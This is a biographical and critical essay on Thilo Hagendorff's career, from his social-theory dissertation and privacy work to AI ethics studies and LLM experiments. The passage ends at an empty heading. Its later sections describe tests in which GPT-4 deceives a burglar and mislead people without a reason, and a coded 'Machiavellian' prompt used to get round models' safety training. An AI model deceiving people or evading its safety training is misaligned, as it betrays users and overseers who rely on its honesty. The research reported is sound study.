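# Thilo Hagendorff: career and main works, from ethics research in Tübingen to AI safety research in Stuttgart

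## Education, doctorate and early work at Tübingen's ethics centre

Thilo Hagendorff, born in 1987, is a German researcher who leads the AI safety group at the University of Stuttgart. The group runs experiments on language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text) to look for behaviour such as deception or resistance to shutdown. Much of this work is relevant to alignment, which means making an AI system behave as its developers or users intend, or in line with stated values. Hagendorff came to the subject from philosophy and social theory, after holding posts in media and technology ethics at the University of Tübingen.

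His career in outline:

- Before 2013: studies in philosophy, cultural studies and German literature in Konstanz and Tübingen (exact years not public)
- 2013: doctorate at the University of Tübingen
- From 2013: research associate at Tübingen's International Center for Ethics in the Sciences and Humanities (IZEW); no public end date
- From 2014: lecturer at the University of Tübingen; no public end date
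- By May 2019: fellow at the Tübingen cluster, the university's Cluster of Excellence "Machine Learning: New Perspectives for Science"; no public end date
- From January 2023: leader of an independent research group at the University of Stuttgart
- No public dates: visiting positions at Stanford, UC San Diego, the research institute ELLIS Alicante and the University of Oslo
- No public dates: teaching at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam

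The early entries are based on the publisher's author note to Hagendorff's *Sozialkritik und soziale Steuerung* (2014). His visiting positions are listed on his University of Stuttgart staff page, and his teaching in Potsdam is listed on his ELLIS Alicante profile.

Hagendorff's move from IZEW to the cluster is hard to date, and the two posts most likely overlapped for a while. In May 2019 the University of Tübingen announced a new lab for the ethics and philosophy of AI in a press release, *Forschung im Bereich KI und Ethik* (2019). Hagendorff was one of the lab's first three fellows, but he still spoke under IZEW's name at a conference that November. IZEW's 2019 annual report does not include him among the people who left that year, and it lists the cluster as one of the centre's own projects. IZEW's co-spokesperson, the theologian Regina Ammicht Quinn, also sat on the cluster's steering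 committee and mentored the new lab.

### A dissertation against moral appeals

Hagendorff's doctoral thesis, *Sozialkritik und soziale Steuerung* (2014, roughly "Social Criticism and Social Steering"), is about why writing that condemns society so rarely changes it. He critiques social philosophy, the field between sociology and philosophy concerned with what is wrong with modern life, such as alienation, loss of identity and the spread of market thinking. In Germany, the field is centred on the Frankfurt School, the tradition of Theodor Adorno and Jürgen Habermas. Hagendorff examines social philosophy using its great rival, the systems theory of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann.

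Luhmann held that older societies were ordered by rank, whereas modern society is split into "function systems" such as the economy, politics, law and science, with no top or centre. Each system deals with the world only in its own terms. Law sorts events into legal and illegal, and the economy runs on payments. A protest outside a factory therefore matters to the firm, as a firm, once sales drop, and to a court once somebody sues. People don't belong entirely to any of these systems, but take part in them as voters, patients or customers. In this theory, "moral communication" has the narrow meaning of showing people esteem or contempt.

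Hagendorff starts from the premise that social philosophers describe alienation because they want a different society, which is tacitly a wish to steer. He argues that criticism and steering have the same structure, since both try to close a gap, whether between a bad state of affairs and a better one or between the facts and a goal. He writes that "criticism is theoretical steering, steering is practical criticism". On this view, a critic who demands what nobody could bring about is only practising rhetoric.

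Such critics want to intervene in the economy, politics and law, where moral blame does not count. A company has to take in more money than it pays out, and a manager who ignores this cannot stay in business, however good the reason. Critics also have no one to blame, because neither "the economy" nor "society" can be addressed. Hagendorff adopts Luhmann's image of moral theory as a lightning rod that conducts anger past the house and into the ground, where it does little damage. Protest movements do little better, because they too depend on moral blame or on fear.

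Hagendorff argues that the steering is done by consultants, therapists, mediators, expert commissions and negotiating rounds, which have grown up "behind the back" of the big function systems and draw on theory that makes no moral demands. They practise what he calls context steering, in which an outsider offers prompts and the organisation changes itself. This takes translation, so somebody who wants a firm to pollute less for moral reasons would talk to its board about costs and legal exposure without mentioning those reasons. Hagendorff calls this "system-adapted enlightenment" in the thesis's subtitle.

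Hagendorff argues that nobody can steer society as a whole, because it is too complex and every large intervention has side effects that nobody can control. He favours the philosopher Karl Popper's "piecemeal" engineering, in which reformers give up on grand designs and make small, local changes.

His second complaint, more of a jibe, is that social philosophers no longer find anything out and instead describe each other. Habermas describes Marx and Weber, Axel Honneth describes Hegel, and Honneth's critics describe how Honneth gets Hegel wrong. He admits in a footnote that his dissertation does much the same. In hindsight, this impatience may look like a first sign of Hagendorff's later experiments.

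A critical theorist can fairly reply that context steering works only on systems that are willing to change. Hagendorff more or less concedes this when he writes that advice succeeds when a system is ready to change itself, and that steering against resistance has severe unwanted side effects. But many of the worst social problems persist because some organisation profits from them and does not want to change. Something has to make it willing, and often that has been moral campaigning, as in the movement to abolish slavery, which led to laws. Once there is a law or a boycott, the adviser can point to a legal risk or a cost, so on this reading the adviser's leverage comes from the critics whom Hagendorff declares powerless.

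Hagendorff considers a milder version of the point from Honneth, who granted that social criticism has only indirect and barely measurable effects but thought that it shifts people's perceptions over long periods. Hagendorff doubts that anyone could trace such shifts to particular philosophical texts. His doubt is fair when applied to texts but much less convincing when applied to movements. He also applies his standard unevenly, since he discounts the slow effects of criticism because no one can demonstrate them, yet largely takes the success of consultants for granted in his introduction.

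The philosopher Charles Taylor argued that every social theory, even one that claims only to describe, contains hidden value judgements. Hagendorff answers that anyone who looks hard enough would find moral commitment even in Luhmann, and that this stretches the idea too far. He may be right, but someone still has to decide which conditions count as problems and what would be better, and a consultant will normally leave that to the client. Critics on the left have long charged that systems theory is "social technology" for the people in power. Hagendorff dismisses this as crude in a footnote, but it has some force here.

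### IZEW and the privacy research

Hagendorff joined the University of Tübingen's ethics centre, the IZEW, in the same year he took his doctorate with this thesis against moral appeals. The centre grew out of a discussion group on ethics in the natural sciences that began in 1985. The university founded it in 1990 on the recommendation of the state parliament, according to the university's *History of the Ethics Center*. It belongs to no single faculty. Its staff study ethical questions that arise in the sciences and from their use, usually with people from the disciplines concerned, and help to train teachers. By 2019 more than 60 people worked there on over 30 projects. Outside grants supplied 78.9 per cent of the budget between 2010 and 2019, by the IZEW's own figures, so researchers' topics depend heavily on which projects win funding.

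The important project for Hagendorff was Forum Privatheit ("Privacy Forum"), a research network that started in 2014 and was funded by the federal research ministry. According to Forum Privatheit's *Programmheft Jahreskonferenz 2018* (2018), seven institutions took part, bringing together lawyers, sociologists, computer scientists, media scholars and philosophers. IZEW studied the philosophical questions of how privacy is changing and whether people can still run their own lives when so much information about them circulates. The team was to work out criteria for judging new technologies and designing them better, and in 2017 and 2018 it dealt with privacy as a good and with identity protection and democracy, according to the University of Tübingen's project description. It also cooperated with companies, politicians and civil society groups, which made its work somewhat like that of the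 advisory bodies in Hagendorff's dissertation.

It is harder to tell what Hagendorff himself contributed to the network's output. Silbersalz Festival's short biography, *Dr Thilo Hagendorff*, calls him a media scientist and a member of the project. At the network's 2019 conference, on children growing up under surveillance, he spoke about digital media in education and asked whether surveillance can be a form of care. He also worked with sociologists and lawyers from Kassel on a related project, described in University of Tübingen's *Privacy-Arena*. The researchers set out to map public conflicts over privacy and use them to work out what people value about privacy. The project description starts from a doubt about how much control anyone can have over personal data when companies such as Google and Facebook break data protection law.

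### "Das Ende der Informationskontrolle"

That doubt became the premise of Hagendorff's next book, *Das Ende der Informationskontrolle* (2017) ("The End of Information Control"). Hagendorff takes from the sociologist Erving Goffman the idea that people play different and partly contradictory roles before different audiences. This works only while the audiences stay apart. Loss of information control means that this separation breaks down, so that an employer learns what someone meant only for friends, or intimate information becomes public.

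The book describes many cases. A court threw out a judge's ruling because of a photo the judge had posted on Facebook. A young woman had hidden her homosexuality from her family, but they and her friends found out when Facebook added her to a queer discussion group without asking her. Users of a face recognition app identified and exposed Russian porn actresses.

Hagendorff thinks attempts to protect data better will ultimately fail. Digital technology keeps removing "ontological friction", the philosopher Luciano Floridi's term for the obstacles that once slowed information down. Intelligence agencies, data brokers and hackers all exploit this, and networks become more vulnerable as they grow more complex and interconnected. Laws arrive too late, and privacy settings on a social network don't limit what the company itself can see. Encryption helps to a degree, but somebody eventually finds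 a way round every safeguard. Leaving the platforms is also hard, since everyone else is on the same few. Anything that must stay secret therefore belongs in "radically analogue" spaces, away from networked devices and sensors.

For everything else, Hagendorff recommends resilience, by which he means using media on the assumption that any piece of information may get out. People can partly disconnect and accept the inconvenience, or, in the book's more provocative suggestion, they can have less to hide. Hagendorff argues that privacy also shelters domestic violence, and that some calls for it only express a wish to keep breaking norms unpunished. In his view, people lose their freedom through the sanctions that follow surveillance rather than through surveillance itself, and society should reserve those sanctions for conduct that does real harm. He thinks people whose habits are merely unusual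 should display them confidently, so that the public can discuss what was taboo. He had already raised this idea in slides prepared at IZEW for the TA16 technology assessment conference, which close with a quotation from the surveillance researcher Hille Koskela: "Sometimes it is more radical to reveal than to hide."

Two reviewers judged the book very differently. In *Thilo Hagendorff: Das Ende der Informationskontrolle*, a review for the journal *Communicatio Socialis*, Alexander Godulla (2017) had high praise for its precise definitions, its mix of theory and concrete cases, and its technical detail, down to the cables and protocols where risks arise. He was also relieved that Hagendorff was not alarmist. His only real complaint was about the very long sentences, and he expected the complex language to challenge both lay readers and students. He concluded that the book does what it promises.

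Andreas Beinsteiner, a philosopher and computer scientist, was much more critical of the book in *Rezension zu Thilo Hagendorff* (2019). He credited it with a stimulating overview and vivid examples, and above all with showing how badly digitalisation in its present form fits inherited ideas of privacy. But he did not accept that the loss of privacy is harmless, let alone welcome. Hagendorff had argued that the case of activists under dictatorships is an argument against the abuse of power, not against transparency. Beinsteiner asked whether a persecuted activist would find it resilient to give up all privacy. He also asked who decides which breaches of a norm are harmful, and whether a tolerant public is any more realistic than effective data protection in an age of online hate.

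This last point seems the most damaging, because it applies the standard of Hagendorff's own dissertation to him: a critic should demand only what someone can bring about. A tolerant public would require a change in society at large, the kind of change he had treated in the dissertation as out of reach. Users can at least install encryption, which Beinsteiner thought the book could have made more of.

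Beinsteiner also found some moralising in the book, although Hagendorff had promised to avoid it. When Uber used trip data to work out which customers were probably having one-night stands, Hagendorff complained that the public debate was about data protection rather than cheating on partners.

Beinsteiner's broadest criticism is that Hagendorff focuses on information being seen by the wrong people. He writes little about companies that collect data on millions of people, analyse it and use the results to influence behaviour, without publishing any embarrassing details. Shoshana Zuboff had described this business model in a paper that Hagendorff cites, and Beinsteiner thought that taking it seriously would have forced Hagendorff to revise several of his theses. Godulla does not raise the matter. The gap is large, because learning not to feel ashamed when others see their information does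 not protect people from companies that can use it without exposing it.

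## AI ethics at the Tübingen machine learning cluster

The Tübingen cluster is a large research programme on machine learning and its uses in science. The German Research Foundation funds it through the Excellence Strategy, a national scheme for university research. An ethicist there has colleagues who build AI systems.

Hagendorff described his work in *Whoever develops AI systems has great power*, an interview with Cyber Valley, the AI research network of the Stuttgart and Tübingen region. The interview took place after the European Commission proposed an AI Act in 2021. He was studying how far AI ethics achieves what it demands and which subjects it overlooks. He said developers have great power because millions or even billions of people may end up using a single system. He didn't think ethics seminars for computer science students were a cure-all, and he said faculties should create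 an "ethical atmosphere" in which students develop the character traits of responsible developers.

### "The Ethics of AI Ethics"

By 2019, companies, governments and research bodies had published dozens of ethics codes for AI. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2020) compared 22 of them and concluded that they most often do not affect what developers do.

Hagendorff searched six databases for phrases such as "AI ethics" and "AI guidelines", followed the first 25 results, and checked what he found against a public inventory. He left out documents more than five years old, most national ones and most company policies. He kept government-backed texts from the EU, the United States and China, and well-known lists from firms such as Google and Microsoft. He counted a theme only if a document devoted at least a paragraph to it, unless the whole document was very short. He admits that the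 sample leans towards Western countries and excludes non-English documents.

Privacy and fairness each appear in 18 of the 22 guidelines, accountability in 17, and transparency, safety and the common good in 16 each. Only three discuss protecting whistleblowers. Two discuss hidden costs, such as energy use and the poorly paid "clickwork" of labelling training data. Hagendorff noticed that the most common themes are those for which engineers have a technical fix, or could build one.

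He linked this to the psychologist Carol Gilligan's claim that men tend to approach moral problems through justice and logic, and women through care. Women made up 41.7 per cent of the guidelines' authors, but only 31.3 per cent once he excluded the reports of AI Now, a research institute led by women. Those reports also discussed AI's social and ecological setting the most. This argument is the weakest part of the study, because only eleven documents had author lists that he could count, and AI Now differs from Google or the OECD in many ways besides the sex of its authors.

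Hardly any of the guidelines deal with political abuse of AI, such as propaganda bots and deepfakes. Hagendorff thought other gaps were excusable. In a passage that reads oddly now that he leads an AI safety group, he called artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) and machine consciousness "purely speculative", and wrote that "real" experts generally find the idea of strong AI rather absurd. He accepted that guidelines could discuss banning some of this research, since much of the field took the danger seriously.

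The guidelines have so little effect because anyone who breaks one risks little more than some reputation, or perhaps membership of a professional body. Hagendorff suspects that companies like them partly for this reason, since a firm with its own code can suggest to lawmakers that a binding law is unnecessary. In the preprint, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), he cites an experiment in which three software researchers put ethical decisions from working life to 63 students and 105 professional developers. Showing some participants the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, made no statistically significant difference to their answers.

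But that experiment tested only the effect of seeing a code, not the effect of an employer disciplining people for breaking one. Guidelines can also work more slowly, through legislation. The European Commission's expert guidelines, which are among the 22, define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Hagendorff used the same three terms when he explained the proposed AI Act to Cyber Valley, so at least one code helped prepare a law with penalties. He thought the proposal was great, apart from omissions such as military AI.

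His deeper explanation came from the systems theory of his dissertation, though he now allowed for exceptions to its economic logic. One example was Google's withdrawal from the military project Maven after its employees protested, although Hagendorff added that such companies may also fear for their reputation, which is an economic motive.

### From principles to virtues

Hagendorff wanted ethicists to learn much more about the technology. His model for this was a proposal by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues for standard datasheets that record how and why training data was collected, so that engineers can judge whether it suits their purpose. He also wanted ethics to rely less on rules and more on developers' character, including the courage to refuse some work. He wrote that ethics must no longer aim to "limit, control, or steer", but he also called for limits and controls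 in the form of new laws, independent audits, and complaints bodies that compensate people for harm.

In *AI virtues* (2020), Hagendorff proposed a framework of character traits for AI developers, which a journal published in 2022. He took the principles listed in three surveys of AI guidelines, including his own, and asked which trait would lead a developer to satisfy each one without being told. He identified four traits, which were justice, honesty, responsibility and care. A just developer would try to prevent discrimination whether or not a rule required it, and an honest one would be open about technical flaws. He added two "second-order" virtues, prudence and fortitude, to counter "bounded ethicality", the biases and hidden pressures that lead people to act badly without noticing.

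Virtues, however, are no easier to enforce than principles. Outsiders can at least catch a company breaking its published code, but they can't audit its engineers' characters. A possible reply based on Hagendorff's reasoning is that developers who want to act well need less policing, and that organisations should cultivate such people and change their own structures too. This may work where the employer is willing. Elsewhere, the argument of his own dissertation counts against it, because an engineer who keeps turning down profitable work is unlikely to keep the job.

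He had partly anticipated this in the guideline study, where he wrote that systems theory applies to society at large and that individuals can deviate from it. But he was trying to change a whole industry. He cites studies in which ethics professors behaved no better than other academics, which suggests that knowing about ethics is not enough, but these studies don't show that engineers can be trained to be virtuous. The laws and audits look like the more promising part of his remedy.

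Others shared Hagendorff's complaint. *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2023) describes growing criticism of the principles-based approach, including the charge of "ethics-washing" and a suggestion that AI ethics is useless.

In another 2022 article, on blind spots in AI ethics, Hagendorff argued that ethicists had let engineers set the agenda. He said they discussed explainability, fairness and privacy because engineers can measure these, and seldom asked whether anyone should use AI for a given task. He gave Cyber Valley the example of face recognition. Researchers had shown that it works less well for women and people with dark skin, but he asked whether making it work equally well for everyone would improve a contested practice.

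The article also suggests that fully explainable AI would be redundant, since people who know enough to judge its explanations could make the decision themselves. This goes too far, because people can often check an answer they would never have found. The case for the neglected subjects Hagendorff picked out is stronger, since a developer can't fix clickwork, environmental damage or the effects of AI on animals by adjusting a model's error rates.

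### Industry money in machine learning research

Hagendorff had also found that none of the guidelines addressed industry funding of university research. He and Kristof Meding, of Tübingen's Neural Information Processing Group, went on to collect data on the subject. For *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020), which appeared in a journal in 2021, they downloaded the 2015 to 2019 papers from three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR, and could search the text of 10,772 of them. A script searched the authors' affiliations for the names of universities and companies and sorted the papers into academic, industrial and mixed.

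The share of mixed papers rose by about 3.6 percentage points a year. The purely academic share fell by 2.9 points a year, and the purely industrial share hardly changed. Between 15 and 20 per cent of the purely academic papers named a company in their acknowledgements. Only three papers in the collection contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement.

Hagendorff and Meding compare this with medicine, where journals require authors to name their funders. Doctors tend to believe that small gifts from drug companies don't influence them, but studies have found that they do. However, declaring an interest may make experts feel free to exaggerate.

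The conferences had mostly not asked for such statements, so the figure of three is less damning than it sounds. NeurIPS introduced a compulsory funding disclosure in 2020, just after the period studied. A keyword search of the acknowledgements doesn't show whether a company is named because it gave a grant or because a colleague there helped. The method also misses researchers who work for both a university and a company but list only the university.

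The main limitation is that the numbers don't measure whether company money changed what researchers studied or reported. Hagendorff and Meding accept this and say that finding out would take in-depth qualitative research. They expect the money to mainly affect the choice of topics.

Several of their other results favour industry. Industry papers were cited more, though this may be partly because companies hire academics who are already successful. They also took up "adversarial" methods and "reinforcement" learning about two years before academic papers did. The researchers conclude that academia has no clear ethical "superiority", because words such as "privacy", "fairness" and "accountability" were almost as common in industry papers as in academic ones. This is weak evidence, because a paper can mention privacy without discussing it seriously. But the share of women was 4.1 percentage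 points lower among industry authors than among academic ones, and 7.3 points lower among last authors, who are usually the most senior.

### Speciesism in AI

In *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022), Hagendorff, Leonie Bossert of IZEW, Princeton contractor Yip Fai Tse and the philosopher Peter Singer looked for speciesism in AI systems. Speciesism means giving the interests of some beings less weight only because of their species. Singer, author of *Animal Liberation* (1975), did much to popularize the term. He and Bossert wrote the paper's moral argument, while Hagendorff ran the tests and wrote the other sections. Hagendorff has also written a book on animals and politics.

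The moral argument starts from the premise that any animal able to feel pain has an interest in avoiding it. On this view, an animal's species is no good reason to discount that interest, so similar interests deserve equal consideration. Most of the paper's examples compare farmed animals with pets, not with humans. This makes the argument easier to accept, since a reader can question why a pig should count for less than a dog without thinking that a pig matters as much as a person.

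The first tests were on image recognition. Popular training datasets mostly show pigs, cows and chickens outdoors, although the great majority of these animals live in factory farms. Hagendorff collected 100 pictures each of free-range hens, factory-farmed hens, free-range pigs and factory-farmed pigs, and ran five standard image classifiers on them. All five were less accurate on the factory-farmed animals, and for four of them the gap was between 21 and 46 per cent.

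He then studied how language technology represents animals. In word vectors, which represent words as numbers based on the words that appear near them, the names of farmed animals were closer to words like "ugly" and those of pets were closer to words like "cute". When he asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, what dogs are good for, it produced "companionship, hunting, herding, protection". For pigs, it produced "pork, bacon, ham, sausages". This test was somewhat loaded, because the question is about usefulness and the prompt included a sample answer that listed wool and meat for sheep.

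The results from Delphi, a system trained to make moral judgements, are harder to explain away. It rated killing a cat or a dog as wrong and killing a pig as okay, even "after it has lived a miserable life in a factory farm". But it rated killing a pig on the street as cruel. Hagendorff's staff page also lists, under 2022, an article he wrote with David Danks on the ethical and methodological challenges of building such "morally informed" systems.

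Hagendorff and colleagues argue that developers should build models that represent the world as it should be, rather than as it is. They therefore consider a model biased if it sees little wrong with killing a pig for meat. Calling this a bias seems strange, because most people eat meat and share that view, and Hagendorff and colleagues agree that the systems capture what a large majority thinks and does. But accuracy doesn't settle the matter, since nobody would excuse a racist model for accurately reflecting a racist society.

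That is a good answer to the claim that accuracy is enough. But it doesn't show that the common view of animals is a prejudice, and anyone who rejects Singer's argument can also reject the charge of bias. The image results don't depend on Singer's argument, because the image datasets are factually inaccurate.

### The 2025 tests of language models

Three years later Hagendorff returned to the question with the independent researcher Monika Jotautaitė, the psychologist Lucius Caviola and David Brewster of Harvard. For *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), they used a language model to write 1,003 first-person statements, such as one about loving a new pigskin jacket, and checked them by hand. They then asked 17 language models whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average the models classified 86 per cent of the statements as speciesist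 but only 34 per cent as wrong. They judged statements about using animals for fur wrong most often (49 per cent) and statements about meat least often (28 per cent), a pattern similar to Western opinion. Newer or more capable models did not consistently judge more statements wrong.

A second study gave seven models questionnaires and dilemmas that psychologists had used on people. On a scale from 1 (least speciesist) to 7 (most speciesist), the models scored between 1.8 and 3.3, while Americans had averaged about 3.6. But when the models had to choose which of two sinking boats to save, they nearly always picked one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference for humans than adults or children had shown.

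In a third task, which helps explain this, a human and a chimpanzee are both dying and there is medicine for only one. People favoured the human whatever the two patients' mental abilities. The models showed no preference when the abilities were equal, and five of the seven favoured the chimpanzee when it was the more able. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models give cognitive capacity more weight than species, and usually save humans because they treat humans as having more of it. But the scenarios highlighted capacity, and the researchers didn't test whether highlighting an irrelevant trait would have had the same effect. The questionnaires were probably also in the models' training data.

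In the last study, four models continued sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. They complied with the prompt 59.4 per cent of the time on average when the animals were pigs, cows or chickens, but objected or refused 95 per cent of the time when they were cats, dogs or dolphins. They justified the violence in 19.4 per cent of the texts about farmed animals and 0.6 per cent of those about the other animals. The sample was small, at 660 hand-coded texts, including answers to a separate set of stereotypes. Developers have since replaced all the models in these studies with newer ones, so the exact percentages are mainly of historical interest.

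The old objection applies most clearly to the 1,003 statements. A model gets full marks only if it condemns every one of them, including the remark about the jacket, so the 34 per cent partly measures how far models agree with the researchers' ethics. The paper defines a fairness bias as a departure from a moral standard rather than from average opinion, which leaves open whose standard it should be. It describes reducing speciesism in models as desirable if speciesism is unjustifiable, or if society at least undervalues farmed animals.

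They also argue that models shape opinion as well as reflect it, so a model that repeats the common view helps to entrench it. That is plausible, but a model that condemns meat would shape opinion too. Its developers would be pressing a minority view on a very large number of users, which is the kind of power Hagendorff had warned about in the Cyber Valley interview.

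## The move to Stuttgart and psychological experiments on language models

Hagendorff started work at the University of Stuttgart in January 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. His reasons for leaving Tübingen are not public.

The post belongs to the Interchange Forum for Reflecting on Intelligent Systems (IRIS), a network in which researchers from different faculties study AI and its effects on society. It was funded by IRIS3D, a project within the network whose three Ds stand for diversity, demography and democracy. The University of Stuttgart announced that the state of Baden-Württemberg would contribute about 3.4 million euros. The project was meant to keep prejudices out of AI systems, make them easier for older people to use, and find ways for digital technology to strengthen democracy. It pays for three research groups for five years each. It also supports six "tandems"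 between faculties, according to the University of Stuttgart's *Reflecting Intelligent Systems for Diversity, Demography, and Democracy*.

In Germany, researchers with a doctorate usually work on fixed-term contracts under a professor, who largely decides what the team studies. Independent group leaders are an exception. They have their own staff and budget and choose their own questions, though they aren't professors and their posts usually end with the funding.

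Hagendorff used this freedom. His group began with the ethics of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), which fits a project on the social effects of AI. But the same grant also supported an experiment on whether language models can lie to a burglar, which has little to do with diversity, demography or democracy.

### A map of the ethics of generative AI

In Tübingen, Hagendorff had counted the themes of 22 ethics guidelines. *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (Hagendorff, 2024) did something similar for the research literature. It is a scoping review, which describes what a body of literature covers without trying to settle who is right.

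He searched three databases with 29 keywords, asked an AI-based search engine five questions, and kept the first 25 or 50 results of each search. This gave him 1,674 results from 2021 onwards, or 1,120 without duplicates. After screening titles and abstracts, he kept 162 and added 17 overview papers found in reference lists or published later. He read all 179 documents paragraph by paragraph and labelled every argument about harms, benefits or what people ought to do, adding a new label when no existing one fitted. After merging overlaps, he had 378 issues in 19 topic areas.

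Fairness is by far the most discussed topic. Safety, harmful content, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and privacy come next. Alignment is ninth, and sustainability, art and copyright are near the bottom. Accountability, one of the most common themes in the guidelines, has lost importance. Hagendorff concedes that his search terms influenced the ranking. The ranking also measures only how often researchers write about a problem, which may have little to do with how serious it is.

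In the more provocative part of the review, Hagendorff argues that ethicists write much more about harms than benefits, and that some risks look established only because papers keep citing each other. Many papers warn that language models could help people create pathogens. He traced this claim back to a handful of experiments, which didn't show that models are more help than a search engine. Others repeat that models leak personal information, although models are bad at connecting such information with the right person. Papers on carbon emissions tend to leave out that a human doing the same task emits more. He considers the evidence for cyberattacks, manipulation and job losses similarly thin.

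This is a useful check on careless citation, and it recalls the complaint in his dissertation that social philosophers mostly describe each other. But a handful of experiments can't show that a risk is small, either. The comparison of emissions is also weaker than it seems, because the human still produces emissions while the model works, and people use models for many tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. His doubts about cyberattacks now look weakest, since models have become capable hackers.

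Hagendorff also complained that the literature ignored animals and paid too little attention to AI agents. He wrote that papers looking further ahead often drifted into debates about "fictitious threats", such as existential risk, power-seeking, evasion of shutdown, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. He wanted to stop these subjects from distorting the picture of present risks, but he didn't want researchers to drop them. Two years later, his group was testing whether models sabotage their shutdown.

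### The bat problem

The review called for more empirical evidence, and Hagendorff was already producing some. With Sarah Fabi of UC San Diego and Michal Kosinski of Stanford, he gave ten OpenAI models and 455 people a set of problems that easily lead to a wrong answer. They published the results in 2023 as *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*.

In one type of problem, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days. How long does it take to fill half the cave? The answer is 59 days, because the colony doubles on the last day, but many people say 30. Psychologists attribute the answer of 30 to fast, automatic "system 1" thinking. Getting to 59 usually takes slow, deliberate "system 2" thinking.

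The researchers wrote 150 new problems of this kind, because the famous ones were probably in the models' training data. The earliest models mostly failed to understand the question, and one answered "a lot". Larger models understood it and gave the tempting answer. GPT-3-davinci-003, the most capable model before ChatGPT, gave the tempting answer in 80 per cent of cases and the right one in only 5 per cent, compared with 55 and 38 per cent for the human participants. ChatGPT-3.5 was right in 59 per cent of cases and gave the tempting answer in 15 per cent. ChatGPT-4 was right in 96 per cent and never gave the tempting answer.

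The full title of the paper adds that these biases "disappeared in ChatGPT", meaning that the newer models stopped making the typical human mistake, though strictly this is true only of ChatGPT-4. The finding changed before it reached a journal because the field was moving so fast. In 2022 the three researchers had posted a preprint called "Machine intuition", on human-like intuitive decisions in GPT-3.5.

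The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning, which could explain the change, because a model produces each word based on the words before it and written steps can serve as a notepad. But when the researchers told the models to give the shortest possible answer, ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before, and ChatGPT-4 fell only from 95 to 88 per cent. Hagendorff and colleagues concluded that the models had "well developed intuitions", possibly because similar problems were in their training data.

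They also showed that a model could easily pick up such an intuition. After seven solved examples, davinci-003's accuracy on doubling problems rose from 12 to 92 per cent, though the model may only have learned to subtract one from the number of days.

That reading fits the other half of the study less well. It used 50 questions with a hidden false assumption. A well-known example is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", when it was Noah who took them. These questions vary too much to be solved by a single method, yet the share of correct answers rose from 18 per cent for davinci-003 to 88 per cent for ChatGPT-4.

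Other researchers have reported more mixed results. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, most of the models' wrong answers did not match any known human bias. GPT-3.5 had the highest share of human-like errors, at 21.7 per cent of its responses. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* describes tests of newer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models still showed signs of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging frequency by how easily examples come to mind, when judging how common certain words are. On a logic task, however, they beat the human participants in all but one condition.

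### Lying to a burglar

Hagendorff ran his next experiment alone. In *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), he tested whether models can make someone else believe something false. PNAS published the study in June 2024. Deception normally requires an intention, but Hagendorff looks only at whether a model behaves as if it intended to mislead someone for its own benefit. He doesn't claim that models have intentions.

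He began with a story based on tests that psychologists give to children. In the story, the model is in a house with another person, who wants to see a very expensive object. The object is in room B, but the person does not know this, and the model points to room A. The model must then predict where the person will look. To answer "room A", it has to distinguish the person's belief from the object's actual location. GPT-4 answered correctly 99 per cent of the time.

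In the deception test, the other person is a burglar who wants to steal the object, and the prompt tells the model that it wants to prevent this. The burglar asks where the object is, and the model can deceive him by naming the wrong room. In the complex version, a friend warns the model that the burglar expects a trick. The burglar will avoid whichever room the model names, so the model has to deceive him by telling the truth. In a second set of stories, the model sticks a label on one of two boxes instead of naming a room.

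Hagendorff used 120 variants of each story and ran each variant with the options in both orders. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers in his July 2023 tests.

| Scenario | ChatGPT, rooms | ChatGPT, labels | GPT-4, rooms | GPT-4, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple burglar story | 90 | 98 | 98 | 100 |
| Complex burglar story | 6 | 3 | 12 | 62 |
| Complex story, with step-by-step reasoning | 3 | 4 | 70 | 73 |
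| No burglar | 9 | 36 | 0.4 | 23 |
| No burglar, with Machiavellian prompt | 53 | 49 | 60 | 91 |

Most older models chose roughly at random, even in the simple story. In the complex one, ChatGPT and GPT-4 often mixed up which object was where. GPT-4 did much better when Hagendorff prompted it to reason step by step about what everyone knew and wanted, but ChatGPT did not improve.

The burglar stories test only whether a model can deceive. A model that failed the test would be worse at reasoning, but no more honest. The prompt gives the model a reason to deceive, and most people would also lie to a burglar. ChatGPT often refused to answer the room version until Hagendorff told it to begin its answer with "I would". Hagendorff writes that the study can't show how inclined models are to deceive in general.

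The stories without a burglar come closer to measuring a tendency to deceive, because lying serves no purpose in them. The two models still misled the other person 17 per cent of the time on average, which Hagendorff interprets as slight misalignment. Confusion seems at least as likely an explanation, since most of these cases come from the label stories.

He then tried to make the models more Machiavellian, meaning more manipulative. He asked them to imagine that their wealth was at stake and other people were their rivals, and to describe how they would get their way by unethical means. Part of this prompt was in code, to get around the models' safety training. All four figures rose. ChatGPT's ended up close to the 50 per cent that random choice would produce, so the strange prompt may simply have confused it. GPT-4's 91 per cent in the label stories is harder to dismiss, but it shows that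 a user can push a model into deceiving someone, not that the model would do so unprompted.

Hagendorff thought the models' deception mostly agreed with human morals, and he considered it speculative that a model might develop hidden goals and deceive its supervisors. Marketplace's *AI is learning how to lie* (2024) reported that he found the models' ability to deceive "surprising" but was not troubled by it at that stage. His group returned to the question of whether models tend to deceive in 2026.

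Developers have since replaced the models tested in both experiments, so the scores record what AI could do in 2023, but the method has stayed relevant for longer.

### Machine psychology

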